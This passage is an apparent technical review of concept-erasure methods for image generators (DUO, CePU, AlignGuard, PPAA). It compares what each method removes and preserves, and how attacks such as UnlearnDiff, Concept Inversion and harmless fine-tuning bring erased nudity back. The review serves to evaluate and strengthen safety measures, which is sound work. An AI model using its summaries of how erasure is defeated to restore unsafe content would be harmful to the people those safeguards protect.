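On V8, every method removed Jolie completely, but the older preference methods also made the other four much harder to recognize. Their recognition rate fell from 67.97% to 26.17% with DUO and to 55.08% with CePU. The results for Brad Pitt were similar, at 28.13% with DUO and 58.59% with CePU.

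The table uses $\beta = 250$ for the older preference methods and 1,000 for CePU. Patel and colleagues rank methods by the same kind of harmonic mean they used in their object tests. On this measure, AlignGuard scores 49.4 at $\beta = 250$ but 69.3 at $\beta = 500$, close to CePU's 71.0. At $\beta = 500$, it keeps the others at 61.33% but still draws a recognizable Jolie 20.31% of the time. CePU's result is better for a developer who needs the face gone, but its lead in the overall score is much smaller than in the main results.

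V7 was harder, and CePU left Jolie recognizable in 12 of the 64 images (18.75%). Lowering $\beta$ to 500 reduced this to three images but also lowered recognition of the other people to 43.36%. FADE, which doesn't use preferences, removed Jolie completely and kept recognition of the other people at the same level, but it changed unrelated images more, with an LPIPS of 0.075 against 0.020.

### Do the older losses fail on few-step models?

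In tests by Patel and colleagues, the older objectives Diffusion-DPO, DUO and AlignGuard removed between 90% and 93% of detections on V8 and between 89% and 98% on SD-Turbo. Patel and colleagues say that these objectives transfer poorly to few-step models and that this makes forgetting ineffective, but their results don't support such a strong claim. DUO removed 98% of the I2P detections on V8, compared with 93% on the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that DUO erases less after distillation.

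The older losses look ineffective at higher values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 500$, which Park and colleagues recommended for a web service running Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO left 2,920 of the 3,120 detections on V8. But Patel and colleagues lowered the learning rate as they raised $\beta$. At this setting it was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a third of what Park and colleagues used, so after only 500 updates the model may not have trained for long enough. Patel and colleagues also report no results for the older losses below $\beta = 100$, where erasure would probably have been stronger.

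In the experiments, CePU removes at least as much unsafe content as the older methods while changing other pictures less, especially on V8 and SD-Turbo.

It's unclear how much of CePU's lead comes from the consistency error. As in the object tests, part of it may come from CePU's broader retention term. Patel and colleagues varied the weight of this term but don't report adding it to an older loss. CePU also did very well on SD-Turbo, which its developers didn't train for consistency, and this is another reason for doubt. Patel and colleagues conclude that CePU captures something general about few-step models, but better retention would explain the result equally well.

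### Another explanation: fragile models

Ziv and Sharif didn't test preference methods, but they studied why other erasers do worse on fast models. After erasure with ESD, NudeNet still flagged 8.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 15.0% from Turbo. They first checked whether training for speed and training for erasure pull the weights in opposite directions, and found that the two gradients were almost perpendicular. They also identified two other problems.

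Heavily distilled models are fragile. When Ziv and Sharif made tiny random changes to the weights, the predictions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo shifted about twice as much as those of its teacher, and the predictions of FLUX.1-schnell shifted more than four times as much as those of FLUX.1-dev. The heavily distilled models were also more sensitive to small changes in the noisy image, especially when it was nearly pure noise.

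The second problem affects ESD in particular, because it works from the difference between the model's predictions with and without the unwanted word. Distillation often builds guidance into the prompted prediction, while the unprompted one changes only as a side effect. Turbo's difference for "nudity" was larger than its teacher's and pointed in a largely different direction (cosine similarity 0.30). Preference losses don't use this difference, so they should avoid the second problem. Fragility, however, could affect any method that changes the weights.

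Ziv and Sharif's own eraser, DICE, keeps ESD's target but makes two main changes. It trains on finished pictures with noise added at every level, instead of on the model's own half-finished ones. It also keeps the model's predictions close to those of the frozen few-step model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, DICE cut the share of images that NudeNet flagged from 32.3% to 3.2%, with a small loss in quality. The share flagged by a second detector fell only from 66% to 43%.

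Preference methods already train on finished pictures with added noise, and CePU's retention term resembles DICE's second change. When Ziv and Sharif replaced their retention term with the standard training target for flow-matching models, the share of flagged images rose from 3.2% to 12.5% on Turbo and from 4.6% to 10.3% on FLUX.1-schnell. A retention term suited to few-step models can therefore improve erasure as well as quality, which makes it more likely that part of CePU's lead comes from its retention term. Training Diffusion-DPO with CePU's retention term on the same model would show how much the consistency error adds.

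## Checking what was removed and what was lost

Park and colleagues describe DUO as removing visual features from the model itself, whereas a prompt-based eraser changes how the model responds to words. To test this, a developer has to measure separately whether the unsafe content is gone, whether harmless things that look like it survived, and whether the model still draws everything else as well as before. No single score covers all three, because a model that produces only grey static would pass any test for nudity and the unmodified original would pass every test of preservation.

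### Whether the unsafe content is gone

Under ordinary prompts, DUO rarely produces the content it was meant to remove. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) compared DUO with six other erasers and their own method, PPAA, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They recorded how often nudity prompts produced nudity before an attack altered the prompts. They also used CMMD to measure how much each model's images for 5,000 COCO captions differed from the original model's. The table shows five of the methods, and lower is better in both columns.

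| Method | Nudity prompts that succeeded | CMMD on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41% | 4.05 |
| ESD | 26% | 13.94 |
| PPAA | 8% | 1.43 |
| DUO | 2% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 139.47 |

STEREO searches for prompts that recover the concept and then erases those too. It removed everything, but ordinary pictures changed about twenty times as much as with DUO.

PPAA's result weakens the case for training on images, because PPAA works entirely through the text. Like UCE, it changes only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, yet it let through a fifth as many nudity prompts as UCE did. So part of DUO's lead over ESD and UCE comes from weaknesses in those two methods rather than from a limit of text-based erasure.

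These figures measure only the generated images. A network that can no longer represent a naked body would score the same as one that still can but tends to generate clothed bodies.

### Ketchup, jam and people

A model could lose the ability to draw blood by getting worse at drawing anything red and wet, including ketchup, and a violence detector would not show the difference. Park and colleagues tested for this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts for harmless things that resemble unsafe content. For each prompt, they used LPIPS to compare 128 images from the erased model with the original model's. They tested DUO at a milder setting, meant for models behind a web service, and at a stronger one, meant for models whose weights are public. In the accompanying example images, $\beta$ is 500 at the milder setting and 250 at the stronger one for nudity, and 1,000 and 500 for violence.

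| Erased | Harmless prompt | ESD | UCE | SPM | DUO, milder | DUO, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Woman | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Nudity | Man | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Violence | Ketchup | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Violence | Tomato sauce | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Violence | Strawberry jam | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

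At the milder setting, DUO changed all five look-alikes less than ESD and UCE did, and four of them less than half as much as UCE did. Park and colleagues conclude that DUO preserves look-alikes effectively compared with existing methods. This is true of ESD and UCE, but SPM did better on the red foods. The gaps between SPM and the milder DUO on tomato sauce and strawberry jam are 0.07. With 128 images and standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13, these gaps are more than four times their standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gaps on ketchup, women and men could be due to chance.

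SPM's gate may explain its low scores. A prompt for strawberry jam has little in common with a prompt for violence, so the gate nearly closes and the original model generates the jam almost unchanged. This preserves the jam without showing that SPM has learned to distinguish it from blood. DUO's adapter has no such gate and acts on every image, so its scores are better evidence of how precisely the training targeted blood.

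At the stronger setting, DUO changed pictures of women almost as much as ESD did, while pictures of men changed far less. One reason may be that the prompt "naked" mostly produced women in the training pairs. But UCE and SPM also changed women more than men, so the original model is probably also a cause. If that model sometimes drew women in revealing clothes without being asked, removing nudity should change those pictures, and the improvement would appear as a loss in the LPIPS score.

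LPIPS also doesn't show whether the jam still looks like jam, since a different jar of jam and a jar of gravel could both raise the score. Patel and colleagues used a classifier to check what the pictures showed in their test with dog breeds, but CePU's training had included pictures of the similar breeds. The DUO test is harder in this respect because none of its violence prompts asked for food. A stricter test would check the content of look-alikes that were absent from training.

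Preservation scores mean little without a measure of how much unsafe content was removed. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) reports both the share of images that still show the unsafe target and a score, called pinpoint-ness, for how well closely related concepts survive.

| Method | Images still showing the target (lower is better) | Pinpoint-ness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 | 0.589 |
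| UCE | 0.604 | 0.550 |
| SLD | 0.340 | 0.527 |
| ESD | 0.344 | 0.127 |

UCE preserved related concepts well but hardly removed anything. SLD and ESD removed about the same amount, but ESD did far more damage. The benchmark repeated each measurement with five seeds, and the differences are many times larger than the variation between runs. Park and colleagues' look-alike table can't support this kind of comparison because it doesn't match the methods by how much violence or nudity they removed.

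### General quality

For everything else the model can draw, Park and colleagues used FID and the CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID, nudity erased | CLIP score, nudity erased | FID, violence erased | CLIP score, violence erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.52 | 30.95 | 13.52 | 30.95 |
| ESD | 14.07 | 30.00 | 16.87 | 29.44 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 30.89 | 14.04 | 30.74 |
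| SPM | 14.05 | 30.84 | 13.53 | 30.93 |
| DUO, milder | 13.65 | 19.88 | 13.37 | 30.78 |
| DUO, stronger | 13.59 | 30.84 | 18.28 | 30.18 |

The CLIP score of 19.88 is almost certainly a misprint, probably of one digit. A fall of 11 points would mean that the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions. When ESD-u's score fell to 19 in Liu and colleagues' tests, its FID rose to 117, whereas DUO's FID barely changed here. The stronger setting, which changes the model more, also scores a normal 30.84, and the paper's text describes DUO's scores as comparable to those of the other methods.

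With that correction, DUO is about as good as the older erasers on general quality after removing nudity. After removing violence, the stronger setting has the worst FID in the table.

Park and colleagues also removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different architecture. FID improved from 21.83 to 21.26 at $\beta = 500$ and to 20.49 at $\beta = 250$, the setting that removed more nudity. It's more likely that the training happened to move the pictures slightly closer in style to the COCO photographs than that it made the model better at ordinary pictures. They report no CLIP scores or look-alike test for this model, so the result mainly rules out a large loss of quality.

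On Stable Diffusion 1.4, moving from the milder to the stronger setting for removing nudity raised LPIPS for pictures of women from 0.33 to 0.55, but FID barely changed, from 13.65 to 13.59. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can stay flat even when every picture changes, as long as the new pictures are about as realistic as the old ones.

The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. DUO has a better FID than UCE in Park and colleagues' tests, but a worse CMMD in those of Chatthee and colleagues. The two metrics use different formulas, but the references also differ. The FID test compares each model's images with photographs, while the CMMD test compares them with images from that model's own original. DUO's images may therefore be slightly more realistic than UCE's, yet further from those of its original model. The comparison with the original is the relevant one for a developer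 who has promised users that nothing else will change.

### Damage that FID and the CLIP score miss

Neither score reliably catches errors of detail, such as the wrong number or color of objects. TIFA, a benchmark that Yousaf and colleagues used to test safety methods, tests for these errors with 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about details such as objects, colors, numbers, materials and activities. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated images, and the TIFA score is the percentage of correct answers.

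| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | TIFA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| SLD | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 |

DES retrains the text encoder to map unsafe prompts to embeddings near that of a safe prompt. This improved the model's FID but lowered its TIFA score by 4.7 points. SLD has the same CLIP score as DES and a much worse FID, but it follows prompts more accurately, so a developer who relied on FID would have chosen the less accurate model.

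The damage was also uneven. With DES, the score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1, although the training had targeted sexual content. The CLIP score stayed near 0.30 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) for every category, including food. DES also did worse on a second benchmark, GenEval, which checks simple compositions such as two named objects in one picture. Its average there fell from 60.8 to 56.7.

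The study by Yousaf and colleagues doesn't include DUO, and AlignGuard is the only method in it that uses a preference loss. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AlignGuard's TIFA score was 75.9, compared with 79.1 for the original model. The largest losses were on activities (72.3 to 66.9) and materials (87.6 to 83.3), while counting improved by about a point. AlignGuard therefore does some hidden damage, but no more than SAGE (75.7 on the same model), which Yousaf and colleagues designed specifically to prevent such damage.

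Their explanation for the damage doesn't apply to DUO, which trains the image network rather than the text encoder. In the methods that retrain the text encoder, they found that the vectors for different prompts had moved closer together and that some had different neighbors. This could make it harder for the image network to distinguish, for example, "three dogs" from "two dogs". TIFA fell most in the categories where these changes were greatest. Nobody seems to have run TIFA on a model trained with DUO or CePU. Doing so would take little compute, since the benchmark needs only one image per prompt.

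### Harmless things that accompany the unsafe content

Removing a concept from an image generator can also remove concepts that often appear with it. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* shows models that could no longer draw a recognizable person after nudity was removed, even for the prompt "a person". Similarly, models that had lost Van Gogh's style stopped drawing stars, and models that had lost the tench, a freshwater fish, stopped drawing fresh water. Ordinary quality scores don't measure whether specific associated concepts like these remain.

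The paper proposes a score for this, called CARE. The tester picks a companion $w^*$, such as "person" for nudity, and generates $S$ images from prompts that mention it. CLIP then compares each image $x_s$ with the companion and with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of 80 object names from COCO. The score is the share of images for which the companion is the best match:

$$\text{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{CLIP}(x_s, w^*) = \max_{w \,\in\, \{w^*\} \cup \mathcal{O}} \text{CLIP}(x_s, w)\Big]$$

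Random guessing among 81 names would score about 1%. Across several methods and the three erased concepts, the score correlated closely with human counts of images containing the companion (0.905). The two differed on people in STEREO's images, because human checkers counted barely recognizable figures that CLIP often missed.

The paper tests eleven baselines, including ESD, UCE and SPM, but not DUO or AlignGuard. Its argument suggests that methods trained on well-matched pairs should do well here. Both images in a DUO pair for nudity contain a person, so the loss does not train the model to forget people, and it actively rewards drawing the person in the safe image. AlignGuard's rewritten captions offer less protection, because a rewrite can remove the person along with the harm. DUO should still be checked, because its LPIPS for women is 0.55 at the stronger setting. That could reflect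 a change of clothes and pose, or women who are hard to make out, and the CARE score would help distinguish the two.

### Whether the noise-prediction error captures meaning

The strongest published criticism of DUO is Chatthee and colleagues' argument that denoising, which it trains on, mainly captures low-level visual structure rather than meaning. Raising the noise-prediction error on a naked figure makes the model worse at denoising that figure but doesn't force it to draw something else. The model might then produce an uglier picture of the same naked person, and the developer would have lost image quality without removing the content.

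As stated, this criticism describes only half of DUO's loss. The other half lowers the error on the dressed version of the same picture, so the model does learn what to draw. The criticism fits one-sided losses better, since they have no preferred image. It also applies when the errors on both images rise together, as Fu and colleagues observed in training on general preferences.

The noise level also affects how much the prediction error reflects the picture's content. Predicting the noise in a slightly grainy picture depends mostly on texture, but heavy noise hides the texture, so the network has to rely on what the picture seems to contain. DUO draws its timesteps from the whole range, so its loss combines both kinds of error.

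Chatthee and colleagues didn't test the argument directly, but their comparison offers some evidence. They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time: four celebrities, four painters' styles, four characters or products such as Mickey Mouse and the MacBook, and nudity. They generated 100 images of each erased concept and used a classifier to check whether the concept still appeared. For celebrities and styles, they also measured how much pictures of 50 other celebrities or 50 other styles differed from the original model's. They then varied the strength of each method that allowed it and plotted how much it erased against how much it preserved.

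PPAA, their own method, specifies the change in meaning explicitly. The user names a broader concept to fall back on, such as "person" for Barack Obama. Let $p_e$ be the text vector of the erased concept, $p_g$ that of the broader one, and $W_0$ and $W$ a cross-attention matrix before and after training. PPAA minimizes two penalties:

$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\; 0\big)$$

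$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\; 0\right)$$

PPAA's first penalty pushes the new output for "Barack Obama" away from the old one until their similarity is no more than $m_{\text{push}}$. The second keeps the new output from drifting too far from "person". With $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.4$, the value PPAA uses, a concept that starts with a similarity of 0.5 to the broader one has to keep at least 0.2. Both penalties stop once the output has moved far enough, unlike a preference loss, which has no finite minimum in erasure. PPAA also borrows DUO's retention term on pure noise and adds a penalty on changes to the broader concept. Removing both protections together made the results worse, but this doesn't show how much DUO's term contributes.

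On nudity, the curves for DUO and PPAA were comparable. On celebrities, styles and characters, DUO did clearly worse.

DUO's success with nudity is evidence against the broad claim that noise-prediction error carries too little meaning to remove a concept. Nudity might be a special case, but DUO's poor results on Van Gogh's style make that harder to argue. Clothing changes a large area of the picture and much of its color, while two people's faces can differ in only a few small details. If that difference explained the nudity result, DUO should also have been good at removing a painting style, since brushwork and color are very low-level features.

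The failures also all involve targets with no natural safe counterpart, which makes closely matched pairs harder to create. Chatthee and colleagues used DUO's official code and recommended settings, but they don't describe the pairs they made for the new categories. Poorly matched pairs could explain the results at least as well as the limits of the error itself. The comparison may also slightly favor PPAA on celebrities, because Chatthee and colleagues tuned its settings on a separate set of celebrities.

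Differences in the preservation tests explain only part of the pattern. The nudity comparison tested preservation only on ordinary COCO scenes, which are easier to protect than 50 other celebrities. But the character and product comparisons also used only COCO scenes, and DUO still lost. It also did poorly on celebrities and styles when those comparisons used COCO captions instead.

Patel and colleagues' results point to a different problem from the one Chatthee and colleagues describe. On the four-step DreamShaper-V8-LCM, DUO did change the targeted content, making Angelina Jolie unrecognizable, but it also made other celebrities much harder to recognize. DUO's outputs under an attack that uses the model's weights give more support to Chatthee and colleagues' criticism, because those pictures are corrupted instead of changed into safe scenes.

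### Evidence that would separate removal from damage

The noise-prediction error is an average over the whole image, but the network predicts noise for each position separately, so the training program can use numbers it already computes to show a developer where the error has risen. For example, if nudity covers a fifth of an unsafe image, a rise of 0.006 in the average error could come from a rise of 0.03 confined to the nudity or a rise of 0.006 across the whole image.

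| Where the error rose | Change inside the nude area | Change elsewhere | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the nude area | +0.030 | 0 | +0.006 |
| Evenly across the picture | +0.006 | +0.006 | +0.006 |

The loss is identical in both cases if the safe image is the same. The first row shows what precise removal would look like, and the second shows general damage. NudeNet could mark the area on images held back from training. The boundary would be rough, because the network uses the surroundings to predict each part of the picture, but the two cases differ enough that this doesn't matter much. No one seems to have published this kind of measurement for any preference-based eraser.

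Generated pictures would provide a second test. The developer could write prompts at increasing distances from the erased content, such as a naked woman, a woman in a bikini, a woman in a summer dress, a woman in a winter coat and a horse. A person who doesn't know which model made each picture would judge whether it matches the prompt and whether it is well made. If training removed nudity precisely, only the first picture should fail to match its prompt, and all five should be equally well made. If the criticism of the noise-prediction error is right, the first prompt would still produce a naked woman, but a badly drawn one. If training also damaged neighboring content, the results would get gradually worse as the prompts get closer to nudity.

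Both tests need a control, because any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. The developer could train a second adapter for the same number of steps on pairs in which both images are safe. Any change this adapter makes to the pictures of winter coats is an effect of training itself, so only the first adapter's additional change can be attributed to removing nudity. To compare methods fairly, the developer would also have to adjust each one until they all remove the same amount of unsafe content. The look-alike test with ketchup and jam didn't include this adjustment.

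## Testing whether the unsafe content can be brought back

A model that no longer draws nudity on request may still be able to draw it. Researchers check this by attacking the model with text prompts, by using its weights, or by training it further.

### The developers' own tests

Park and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two prompt-only attacks, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, and with Concept Inversion, which requires access to the model's weights. For nudity, the defense success rate was close to 90% against all three attacks, and DUO changed harmless images about as little as SPM did. Repeating the training with four random seeds gave similar results.

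More of the attacks on violence succeeded, but the two rates aren't comparable because GPT-4o replaced NudeNet as the judge. GPT-4o flagged any image that might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety, so it could flag a gloomy picture with no violence in it.

The prompt-only tests also used ready-made prompts from the attacks' developers: 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, 250 for violence, and 200 SneakyPrompt prompts. None were designed with DUO in mind. The results show that DUO resists known attack prompts, but an attacker who could study the model might find better ones.

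To test AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues used four attacks to produce innocent-looking versions of their CoProV2 test prompts. The table gives the probability of an inappropriate image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the ordinary test prompts in the first row.

| Prompts | Original model | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoProV2 prompts | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
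| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard did far better than ESD-u under every attack. But compared with ordinary prompts, three of the four attacks produced hardly more unsafe images from ESD-u, and two of those three produced fewer from the original model. Innocent wording helps these prompts get past a text filter, but it doesn't make them a harder test of the model's weights. Only Ring-A-Bell was clearly harder, raising AlignGuard's score from 0.07 to 0.12. MMA-Diffusion was a more serious problem for CePU on DreamShaper-V8-LCM.

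All four attacks work through text. There seems to be no published test of AlignGuard against Concept Inversion.

### An independent comparison

Chatthee and colleagues ran two stronger attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased nudity. UnlearnDiff uses the attacked model's weights to optimize a text prompt against that model. Concept Inversion also uses the weights, but its input doesn't have to correspond to any words. The table shows how often each attack recovered nudity, the rate of nudity before the attack, and the change in ordinary pictures (CMMD). Lower is better for every measure.

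| Method | Before attack | UnlearnDiff | Concept Inversion | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 55% | 92% | – | – |
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| SUMA | 16% | 83% | – | – |
| PPAA | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |
| DUO | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |

MACE and UCE both edit cross-attention, and SUMA is a text-based method designed to resist attacks. The UnlearnDiff attack succeeded about half as often against DUO as against ESD, UCE and MACE. That is a large improvement, but a developer who tried only ordinary prompts would have seen nudity in 2% of images and might have concluded that it was practically gone.

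The 47% is compatible with Park and colleagues' success rate of nearly 90% because UnlearnDiff adapts its prompt to the model and can keep revising it, while the ready-made prompts stay the same. Park and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiff themselves and plotted a better trade-off for DUO than for ESD, UCE and SPM, but didn't state the success rates.

The comparison with PPAA strengthens the case for training on images. PPAA, which works only through the text, came close to DUO under ordinary prompts, but its failure rate rose to 83% under UnlearnDiff. Text-based training can also give strong protection. STEREO's failure rate was only 8%, though it harmed ordinary pictures much more. Chatthee and colleagues group DUO with STEREO as a method optimized for robustness, but unlike STEREO, DUO doesn't train against attacks. Its resistance therefore probably comes from the image pairs and the untrained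 cross-attention layers.

These results are credible partly because Chatthee and colleagues found that their own method, PPAA, did worse than DUO under both attacks. However, the results cover only nudity and a single base model, and DUO did worse on celebrities and artistic styles even without an attack. Chatthee and colleagues also don't report which of DUO's two recommended values of $\beta$ they used.

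### Why one attack succeeds 47% of the time and another 1%

Concept Inversion recovered nudity from DUO in only 1% of cases, although one would expect it to be more dangerous than a word-based attack because it isn't limited to words. The gap between the two attacks comes partly from the tests themselves, since all five models that faced both did better against Concept Inversion. But ESD's rate fell only from 92% to 69%, a much smaller drop than DUO's.

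A possible reason is that, in Park and colleagues' images, DUO produced completely corrupted pictures under Concept Inversion but not under Ring-A-Bell. NudeNet finds no nudity in a corrupted picture, so the attack counts as a failure even though the picture shows damage rather than clean removal.

Preference training may cause the corruption directly. It raises the noise-prediction error on naked figures, so when an unusual input steers the model towards one, the model may fail to turn the noise into a coherent picture. The model may still work properly on ordinary text, where UnlearnDiff can find prompts that bring back recognizable nudity.

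If this explanation is right, the 47% is a better measure of what DUO removed than the 1%. UnlearnDiff doesn't change the weights, so the model could still generate any nudity that UnlearnDiff recovers. Park and colleagues say the model should lose the unsafe features altogether, and by that standard DUO's removal of nudity is incomplete.

The 1% is still useful protection, because an attacker who gets a corrupted picture hasn't obtained an unsafe one. Chatthee and colleagues measured CMMD on ordinary captions without an attack, so it shows that DUO hadn't ruined the model in general, but not how often attacks produce corrupted pictures. Neither team reports how many failed attacks produced corrupted pictures and how many produced coherent, safe ones.

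### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

People who download an open model often train it further, for example to draw in a particular style. Kim and colleagues tested whether this brings back nudity that had been erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased it with ESD and with SDD, which trains the model to treat the unwanted word like an empty prompt. They then fine-tuned the erased models on three sets of anime-style pictures, after checking by hand that none showed exposed body parts. The table gives the percentage of generated images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts.

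| Model | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 24.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |

The original model serves as a control. The same fine-tuning made it slightly less explicit, so the models didn't learn nudity from the pictures. The erased models produced much more nudity because fine-tuning undid part of the erasure. Danbooru had the largest effect, and some of its pictures are sexually suggestive. But even fine-tuning on Pokémon, which contains no people, more than tripled SDD's rate of explicit images.

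Nudity came back before the models had learned the anime style. Kim and colleagues found that the new adapter had partly learned the opposite of the safety adapter. In one test, they trained an adapter on top of an erased model, using five photographs of sneakers. When they used this adapter with the original model, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% for an adapter they had trained without the safety adapter present.

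Their remedy is to detach the safety adapter during fine-tuning and reattach it afterwards:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{new}}$ comes from training on the original weights $W_0$ alone, so there is no safety adapter for the training to undo. The average after fine-tuning was 6.1% for ESD and 1.8% for SDD. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this method. It is less useful for an open release, because a user can leave the safety adapter off. Liu and colleagues advise merging AlignGuard's adapter into the weights to prevent this, but then nobody can detach it for safe fine-tuning.

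Many other erasure methods have the same weakness. Suriyakumar and colleagues found it when they tested seven methods on celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and unsafe content. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that *The Illusion of Unlearning*, by George and colleagues, found a similar result for every method it examined.

Training against attack prompts doesn't reliably keep unsafe content from coming back. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found that safety methods often broke down after harmless fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they saw the same kinds of failure on newer models, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. The methods that broke down include STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both train against attacks. For most of the methods that started out robust, LoRA fine-tuning did less damage than training all the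 weights.

Someone who wants the content back can also train the model on pictures of it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports such a test with Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After a short training run, AdvUnlearn suppressed the style in 72.5% of images, down from 92%. ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune suppressed it in at most 18.5%.

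### Why erasure may not last

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, attribute the return of erased content to the losses used to erase it. Many of these losses never converge to a minimum, while a retention term keeps the weights near their original values. The model therefore ends up close to where it began, at a point that isn't stable under ordinary training, so further training on harmless images can move the weights back.

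The test used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which several methods had erased Van Gogh's style. The further training included no pictures in that style. The table shows the share of images in which the style returned, by number of erasure steps.

| Method | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| EDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
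| SHS | 60% | 35% | 12% |

Longer erasure helped SalUn and SHS a great deal but hardly helped ESD or EDiff. Yuan and colleagues' own method, DiMUM, trains the model to produce specific alternative images in response to the unwanted prompt. It uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss, which has a minimum. After 2,000 steps of DiMUM, the style came back in only 2% of images.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning leaves some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, largely unchanged. When an erased model is fine-tuned, these heads' outputs tend to return close to what they were before erasure. Their erasure method, SHACE, therefore changes only other parts of the network. They report that this makes concepts harder to recover under several kinds of fine-tuning.

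### Preference-trained models remain untested

The fine-tuning results above don't cover any preference-based erasers. Kim and colleagues tested ESD, SDD and MACE, and neither Yuan and colleagues' comparison nor the eleven erasers that Alam and colleagues classify include a preference-based one. There seems to be no published test of DUO, AlignGuard or CePU after ordinary fine-tuning.

The closest evidence is Patel and colleagues' test, in which DUO's erasure of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 survived distillation. That is an easier test than fine-tuning on new pictures, because distillation trains the student to imitate the erased model.

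Yuan and colleagues' explanation suggests that DUO could be vulnerable. In erasure, a preference loss has no finite minimum, and both the reference model and the retention term keep the weights close to their original values. Yuan and colleagues also tested a method, Sfront, that lowers the error on pictures to keep and raises it on pictures to forget, much as a preference loss does when $\beta$ is very small. They used a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled pictures. Further training brought the erased class back in 96% to 100% of images when the attacker had the pictures that Sfront had used for retention, and in 37% to almost 100% when the attacker had similar pictures instead.

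DUO differs from Sfront in two ways that might help the erasure last, though neither guarantees it. The influence of each pair fades as training proceeds, and the model learns from the preferred image what to draw instead, a little like with DiMUM's replacement pictures. Kim and colleagues' Pokémon test would be easy to run on DUO and AlignGuard to check whether their erasure lasts, since the base models and the pictures are public. All three preference methods use LoRA adapters, so the same experiment could also test whether detaching the adapter protects them.

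### What a sound test should include

The attacks a tester needs depend on how the developer plans to release the model. If the weights stay private, prompt-only attacks are enough, as long as the tester creates new prompts against the model after erasure as well as reusing old ones. If the weights will be public, the tester also needs to try attacks that use them and to train the model further, both on harmless pictures and on the erased content.

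Each prompt needs to be tested with several starting noises, because the result can depend on the noise even after erasure. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) found this for ESD and another eraser, Receler. If one starting noise in ten brings the concept back for some prompt, testing with a single image has a 90% chance of missing it, while testing with 20 images from different noises has about an 88% chance of catching it.

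People should label each image in a sample of the attacked images as unsafe, safe and coherent, or corrupted. This would settle what DUO's 1% under Concept Inversion means. The labels would also help to check the automatic judge. When Alam and colleagues compared their combination of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard with three human annotators on 250 images, the combination missed 11% of unsafe images on average and 17% of violent ones.

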